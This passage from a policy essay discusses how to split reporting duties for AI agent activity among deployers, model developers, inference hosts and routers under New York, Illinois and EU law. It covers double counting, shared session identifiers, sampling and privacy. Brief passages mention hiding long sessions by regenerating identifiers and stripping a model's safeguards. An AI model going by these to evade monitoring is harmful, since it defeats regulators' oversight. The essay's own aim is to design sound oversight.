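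Both laws leave out nearly everyone else who handles an agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers under New York's law. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the Illinois law isn't aimed at tools that most businesses build or customise in-house.

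Even the developers don't have to report how people use agents. New York and Illinois require transparency reports that cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither law requires reports of tool calls, running times or approvals. If the bug-fixing agent from the first section ran in New York in 2027, the developer of its closed model might be covered but would have nothing to report about the session, because nothing went wrong.

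The EU's AI Act requires both the provider of a high-risk AI system, which puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Many systems for screening job applicants are high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the rule for deployers. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

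Officials can ask to see a company's logs, but no one has to compile totals from them, so the logging rule alone will not produce statistics on agents. An agent that fixes bugs in ordinary software would probably not be high-risk anyway.

A company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the original firm then stops being the provider of that specific system. The original firm must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A general-purpose scaffold could carry such a notice, and its publisher would then not have to help a company that used it to screen job applicants.

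The Act also treats open-source tools and open-source models differently. Suppliers normally have to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information it needs. People who publish tools or components under a free licence are exempt from this, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are separately exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

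The July amendments also divide supervision by who built the agent. The EU's AI Office will supervise most systems whose model and scaffold come from the same company, while national authorities will generally supervise the rest. A national regulator comparing Claude Code with a local firm's agent built on Claude could find the information split between two offices.

### Control, the loop, size and risk

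Dries Buytaert, founder of the free website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers control testing and release. Product builders control which tools an agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what gets logged. He compares this with road safety, where the government sets separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

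Control helps identify who should answer for harm, but it doesn't reliably show who has the facts. For example, an open-weight developer decides whether to release its model but learns nothing about how people use it afterwards. The EU's log-keeping rule avoids this problem by basing the duty on control of the logs rather than control of the model.

However, a duty that covers only existing records encourages companies to keep none. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, it has a reason to skip them or do them badly. A reporting law for agents would therefore have to list the records each party must create, such as a log of when each session starts and ends.

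Another principle is to assign the duty to whoever runs the agent's loop. For a hosted product, this is usually the vendor, and for a downloaded scaffold, it is the person or company that runs it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) supports part of the case for this. It compares AI agents to human agents, such as employees and brokers, who often know more about their work than the people they work for. AI agents may act too fast for ordinary monitoring, but developers can design them to record everything they do. The loop is the natural place to make that record because every action passes through it.

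Reporting an action need not mean accepting blame for it. Kolt describes a "many hands problem", in which several companies contribute to a system and each may bear some responsibility for the harm it causes. New York's law leaves open who is responsible by allowing a large developer to argue that someone else was. Deployers would have a reason to leave things out of a report if they feared it would count as an admission of fault. A law on agent statistics could therefore state that filing a report does not settle liability.

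Dividing the duty by size is easiest, but the size thresholds in current laws do not measure agent activity. A model can pass the training threshold and have hardly any users, while a smaller model runs millions of agents. The number of models above the threshold will also change without new legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today.

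Training thresholds also leave out most companies that modify models. New York and Illinois count the computing power used for retraining towards a model's total, but New York's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or plans to use. A company that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards using little computing power would therefore probably not qualify, even though its version might be more dangerous than the original.

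The EU regulates AI according to the risk of the activity. This puts the burden where harm is more likely, but it cannot produce a total because low-risk activity isn't counted. It also relies on classifying systems in advance. A coding agent that normally edits test files may be low-risk until somebody gives it access to a company's live database.

A legislature could use a different principle for each part of the duty. Arnold and Llerena suggest that light reporting requirements can cover a wide range of events, while more onerous ones should cover fewer. For agents, the law could require simple counts from all large operators and detailed descriptions only of risky actions. Who reports each figure would then depend on who has the record.

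### The 50-minute agent under a divided scheme

In a simple version of such a scheme, deployers report sessions, developers report the tool calls their closed models request, and inference hosts report totals for open-weight models. Suppose the programmer with the bug-fixing agent works for a company that has to report, and the agent's small open-weight model runs on an inference host instead of the laptop.

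The deployer reports one session of 50 minutes, with 30 tool calls, two approvals and a longest unattended stretch of 25 minutes. The closed model's developer reports 18 tool calls and can say what kind they were. The host reports 15 requests to the small model, 12 of which ended in a tool call. Because each report describes something different, a regulator gets a much better picture from all three than from any one.

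If the regulator adds up the three reports, it gets 60 tool calls (30, 18 and 12), but the agent made only 30. If the code-hosting site also has to count requests from agents, its report adds three more. The request for the bug report, the upload of the new code and the pull request are then each counted three times, once among the deployer's 30 tool calls, once among the developer's 18 and once among the site's three requests.

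The regulator cannot fix this by dividing every total by two, because the right correction depends on how much activity is self-hosted, which is one of the things the regulator is trying to find out. When the small model runs on the laptop, as in the original example, no host reports the 12 local calls, so the raw total is 51 (1.7 times the true number) instead of 63 (2.1 times).

Counting each report as a separate agent would also distort the supervision figures. In the hosted version, the regulator would find one agent with two approvals and three with none, so most agents would seem to have worked unsupervised.

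### Naming one primary reporter

One solution is to name a primary reporter for each figure and use that reporter's number in the official total. Other parties can still report the same activity, but the regulator uses their numbers only as a check.

For tool calls, the rule could be that whoever ran the model reports the call. Exactly one organisation or person runs the model for any given request, so each call would belong in one report. The reporter would be the developer for a closed model run on the developer's own servers, the cloud company for a closed model that it serves itself, the inference host for a hosted open-weight model, and the deployer for a self-hosted model. Routers would never be primary reporters for tool calls, because they only pass requests on.

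The table applies this rule to both versions of the example.

| Reporter | Tool calls it has on record | Calls that count if the small model is on a host | Calls that count if the small model is on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Developer of the closed model | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Inference host | 12, or none if the model is on the laptop | 12 | 0 |
| Code-hosting site | 3 | 0 | 0 |
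| Total | 63, or 51 if the model is on the laptop | 30 | 30 |

The party that runs the agent loop would be the primary reporter for sessions, running times and approvals. Websites would be the primary reporters for outcomes, such as whether a customer later cancelled an order that an agent placed.

The EU uses a similar order for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies an incident must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to Blue Note Logic. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to the text of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A primary-reporter rule for agents would need a similar fallback in case the primary reporter goes out of business or is abroad. Under the EU's order, the authorities may still receive reports of the same incident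 from both companies.

New York and Illinois deal with a different kind of duplication, in which one company must report the same incident to two governments. New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if the developer sends the state a copy of its report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

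A primary-reporter rule needs no new technology and no matching of records, but it keeps the facts in separate reports. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many irreversible actions took place in unsupervised sessions. Developers and hosts can estimate which actions were irreversible, and deployers know which sessions had approvals, but the regulator can't tell from their totals how many of the irreversible actions took place in the unsupervised sessions.

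### A shared session identifier

The regulator could answer that question if every record of a session carried the same label. When the agent starts, the scaffold would create a long random number as the label and attach it to each request it sends to a model. It would also number the tool calls, so that the upload might be call 29 of its session. Each party would include both numbers in its records.

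A regulator that received three records of call 29 from the same session would know to count it once. In the hosted version, the deployer's records contain all 30 call numbers, and each number also appears in the developer's or the host's records. With the small model on the laptop, 12 numbers appear only in the deployer's records, which identifies those calls as self-hosted. The overlap between reports would then help the regulator check a deployer's figures against somebody else's.

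The identifier would help even if the deployer reported nothing. In the example with the small model on the laptop, the closed model's developer could see that the model's 20-minute and 15-minute bursts of activity belonged to one run of about 50 minutes. The developer still wouldn't know about the 12 local calls or the two approvals, though gaps in the numbering would suggest that some calls had gone elsewhere.

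Some of the pieces already exist, such as the optional identifier that OpenRouter uses to group requests. But no published proposal appears to set out a shared session identifier for official statistics, and several details would need rules:

- Routers would have to pass the number on unchanged. A separate hash at each company would make the records impossible to match.
- If a request failed and the scaffold sent it again, both attempts would need the same call number.
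- An agent that starts other agents would have to give them its own session number as well as new ones of their own. Otherwise, one job split among ten agents would look like ten unrelated jobs.

An agent identifier could carry the same number to websites, but sending the number to models would be more useful for statistics on coding agents.

Identifiers depend on the scaffold's cooperation. Someone who wanted to hide a long session could have the scaffold generate a new identifier every few minutes, and the regulator would record many short sessions. The primary-reporter rule would still count tool calls correctly, provided that the models were hosted and the hosts reported. A regulator could therefore use this rule for its basic totals and add identifiers later to study sessions.

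### The cost to small firms

Dividing the duty among several reporters seems to involve more companies than placing it only on model developers, and small firms may already struggle with the records that the EU will require. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* lists proof of log retention among the gaps and notes that teams often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. The July amendments let smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation but left the six-month log-retention rule unchanged.

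Most small firms would have little to do under the primary-reporter rule. If a travel agency uses a hosted agent, the agent's vendor reports the sessions and whoever runs the model reports the tool calls. If the agency assembles its own agent from a free scaffold and a hosted model, the company hosting the model still reports the tool calls. Only the approvals and the exact running time would be missing, and the regulator could estimate those from a survey.

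Larger deployers could save money by reporting at fixed intervals. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for many kinds of incident because companies can then deal with the immediate problem first. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports. For ordinary statistics, a scaffold could count sessions and approvals automatically and produce a file each quarter.

These savings do not help a small firm that runs its own model on its own hardware. It would be the primary reporter for everything its agents did, so a legislature would have to either impose the full cost on it or exempt it and accept the gap in coverage.

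### Privacy when records are linked

Linked records reveal more than separate ones. The closed model's developer knows that somebody fixed a bug, and the host knows that somebody ran tests. An official or a thief who combined their records could follow the agent through the whole 50 minutes. If the agent had helped someone with a divorce or an illness, the combined record could be much more sensitive than anything a single company held.

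A regulator could reduce this risk by never collecting the text. Each party would send only session numbers, call numbers and simple categories, such as whether an action was reversible. An independent statistical office would match the records, publish totals and delete the numbers. Each session would get a new random number, so nobody could use the numbers to track a person from day to day.

The office could also ask for only a sample of sessions. After each quarter, it could choose two digits at random and request the sessions whose numbers ended in them. Because all parties would hold the same numbers, they would all select the same 1% of sessions without consulting each other. Choosing the digits afterwards would stop deployers from numbering embarrassing sessions to keep them out of the sample. A million sessions would yield a sample of about 10,000, enough to estimate a percentage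 to within about one point.

The sample would be poor at finding rare misuse. A group that ran 50 dangerous sessions would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in it. Matching every session would find more such groups but require a much larger store of sensitive records. The official totals don't justify keeping that many records, so a government that wanted to look for criminals would need to make a separate case for doing so, with separate safeguards.

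Secrecy rules can also protect reports after companies file them. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests and publish only anonymised, combined information about them. Agent statistics could have the same protection, although it would not prevent a security breach at the office that holds them.

### Scaffold publishers with nothing to report

Publishers of free scaffolds often have no usage data, and forcing them to collect it would create the privacy problems described earlier.

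Buytaert's account of Drupal suggests a more sensible duty. The Drupal project controls how it handles security flaws in its code. Its security team keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready, then tells site owners to upgrade. But the project isn't responsible for what people publish on their own websites. Similarly, a scaffold publisher could be responsible for the design of its software but not for the sessions that other people run with it.

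Scaffold publishers could help a reporting scheme most by having their scaffolds create session numbers and keep a local record of approvals unless the user turns these features off. The publisher would receive none of these records, but deployers would have them in a common format. Many deployers would probably leave the features on, as most of the applications in the study by Cihon and colleagues kept AutoGen's default settings.

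Companies that sell scaffolds could reasonably be required to include these features. Volunteers facing a penalty could abandon their project or publish it anonymously, so a free software library that provides the features would probably achieve more. The EU's exemption for free tools reflects a similar judgement, though it concerns agreements between suppliers, not statistics.

### Developers outside the law's reach

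The laws already apply to most foreign developers. Crowell & Moring point out that the three state laws cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. The AI Act likewise covers companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. But a regulator may have little power over a company that has no staff, offices or assets in its territory.

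This matters less than it seems to for open-weight models, because when a domestic host runs a Chinese model, the host would be the primary reporter anyway. It matters more when a domestic customer sends requests to a foreign developer's own servers. If the small model in the bug-fixing example ran on such a server and its developer did not report, the reported total would fall from 30 tool calls to 18.

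A fallback rule would recover the other 12. If the party that ran the model was outside the law's reach, the duty would pass to the nearest domestic party with a record, which would be the router if the customer used one and otherwise the deployer. The regulator would need to publish a list of the foreign companies that report, so that routers would know which requests to include in their own figures.

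The fallback fails when there is no domestic party between the agent and its target. Someone abroad could run an agent on a foreign developer's servers and use it to open accounts at a domestic bank. The bank would then have the only domestic record of the accounts, and it might not know that an agent had opened them.
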